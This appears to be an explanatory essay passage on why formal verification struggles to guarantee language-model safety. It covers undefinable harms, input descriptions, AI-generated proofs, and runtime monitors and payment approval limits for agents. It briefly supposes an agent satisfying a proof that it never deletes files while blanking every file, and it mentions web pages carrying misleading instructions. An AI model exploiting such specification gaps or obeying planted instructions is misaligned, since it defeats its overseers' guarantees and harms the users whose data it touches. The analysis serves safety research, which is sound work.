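Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) explain in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that a verifier needs the network, a formal description of the inputs, and a formal description of an unsafe output. The verifier then determines whether any input that fits the first description leads to an output that fits the second. They use verification to find circuits in image-processing networks that provably stay close to the full network across a continuous region of inputs. Both descriptions are easy to write in that setting, as they are for picking the largest of four numbers.

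Nobody has a mathematical definition of harassment. A developer could define it as whatever a grading model flags, but a proof would have to cover the grader's network as well. If the grader missed sarcastic harassment, the guarantee wouldn't apply to it.

Describing the inputs is just as hard. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that proving something about every input in a set is feasible only if a compact symbolic rule describes the set. Without one, a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every input. An evaluator could restrict the claim to prompts that follow a fixed template, but users won't keep to it. The evaluator could instead define the inputs as whatever a second language model produces when it imitates users, but the guarantee would then cover the imitations rather than real users' prompts.

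Better AI may make proofs much easier to produce. According to *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. Proofs are hard to find but easy for a machine to check, so an AI system that proposes a wrong one only wastes time. But a proof checker can't detect a mistake in the statement being proved. For example, a flawless proof that an agent never deletes a customer's files would not rule out the agent overwriting every file with blanks.

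Actual use also involves people, tools and other systems. A user's next message depends on the model's last reply, a web page may contain misleading instructions, and the model may be negotiating with another company's agent. A proof about single replies doesn't cover a whole session. To cover one, researchers would need a formal description of how these people, tools and systems behave, and the guarantee would hold only as far as that description was accurate.

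Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by proving something about the software around the model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, covers monitors that check an agent's actions against formal rules within milliseconds, and programs that check a planned workflow before the agent starts. For example, a payment system might refuse any transfer above $500 without a person's approval. This limit holds whatever the model outputs, and therefore in every regime, and guaranteeing it requires no knowledge of how the network works. But it covers only payments that go through that system, and it doesn't prevent the agent from sending $400 to the wrong person. Preventing that would require a formal rule for who the right person is, and the survey lists translating ordinary language into formal rules as an unsolved problem.
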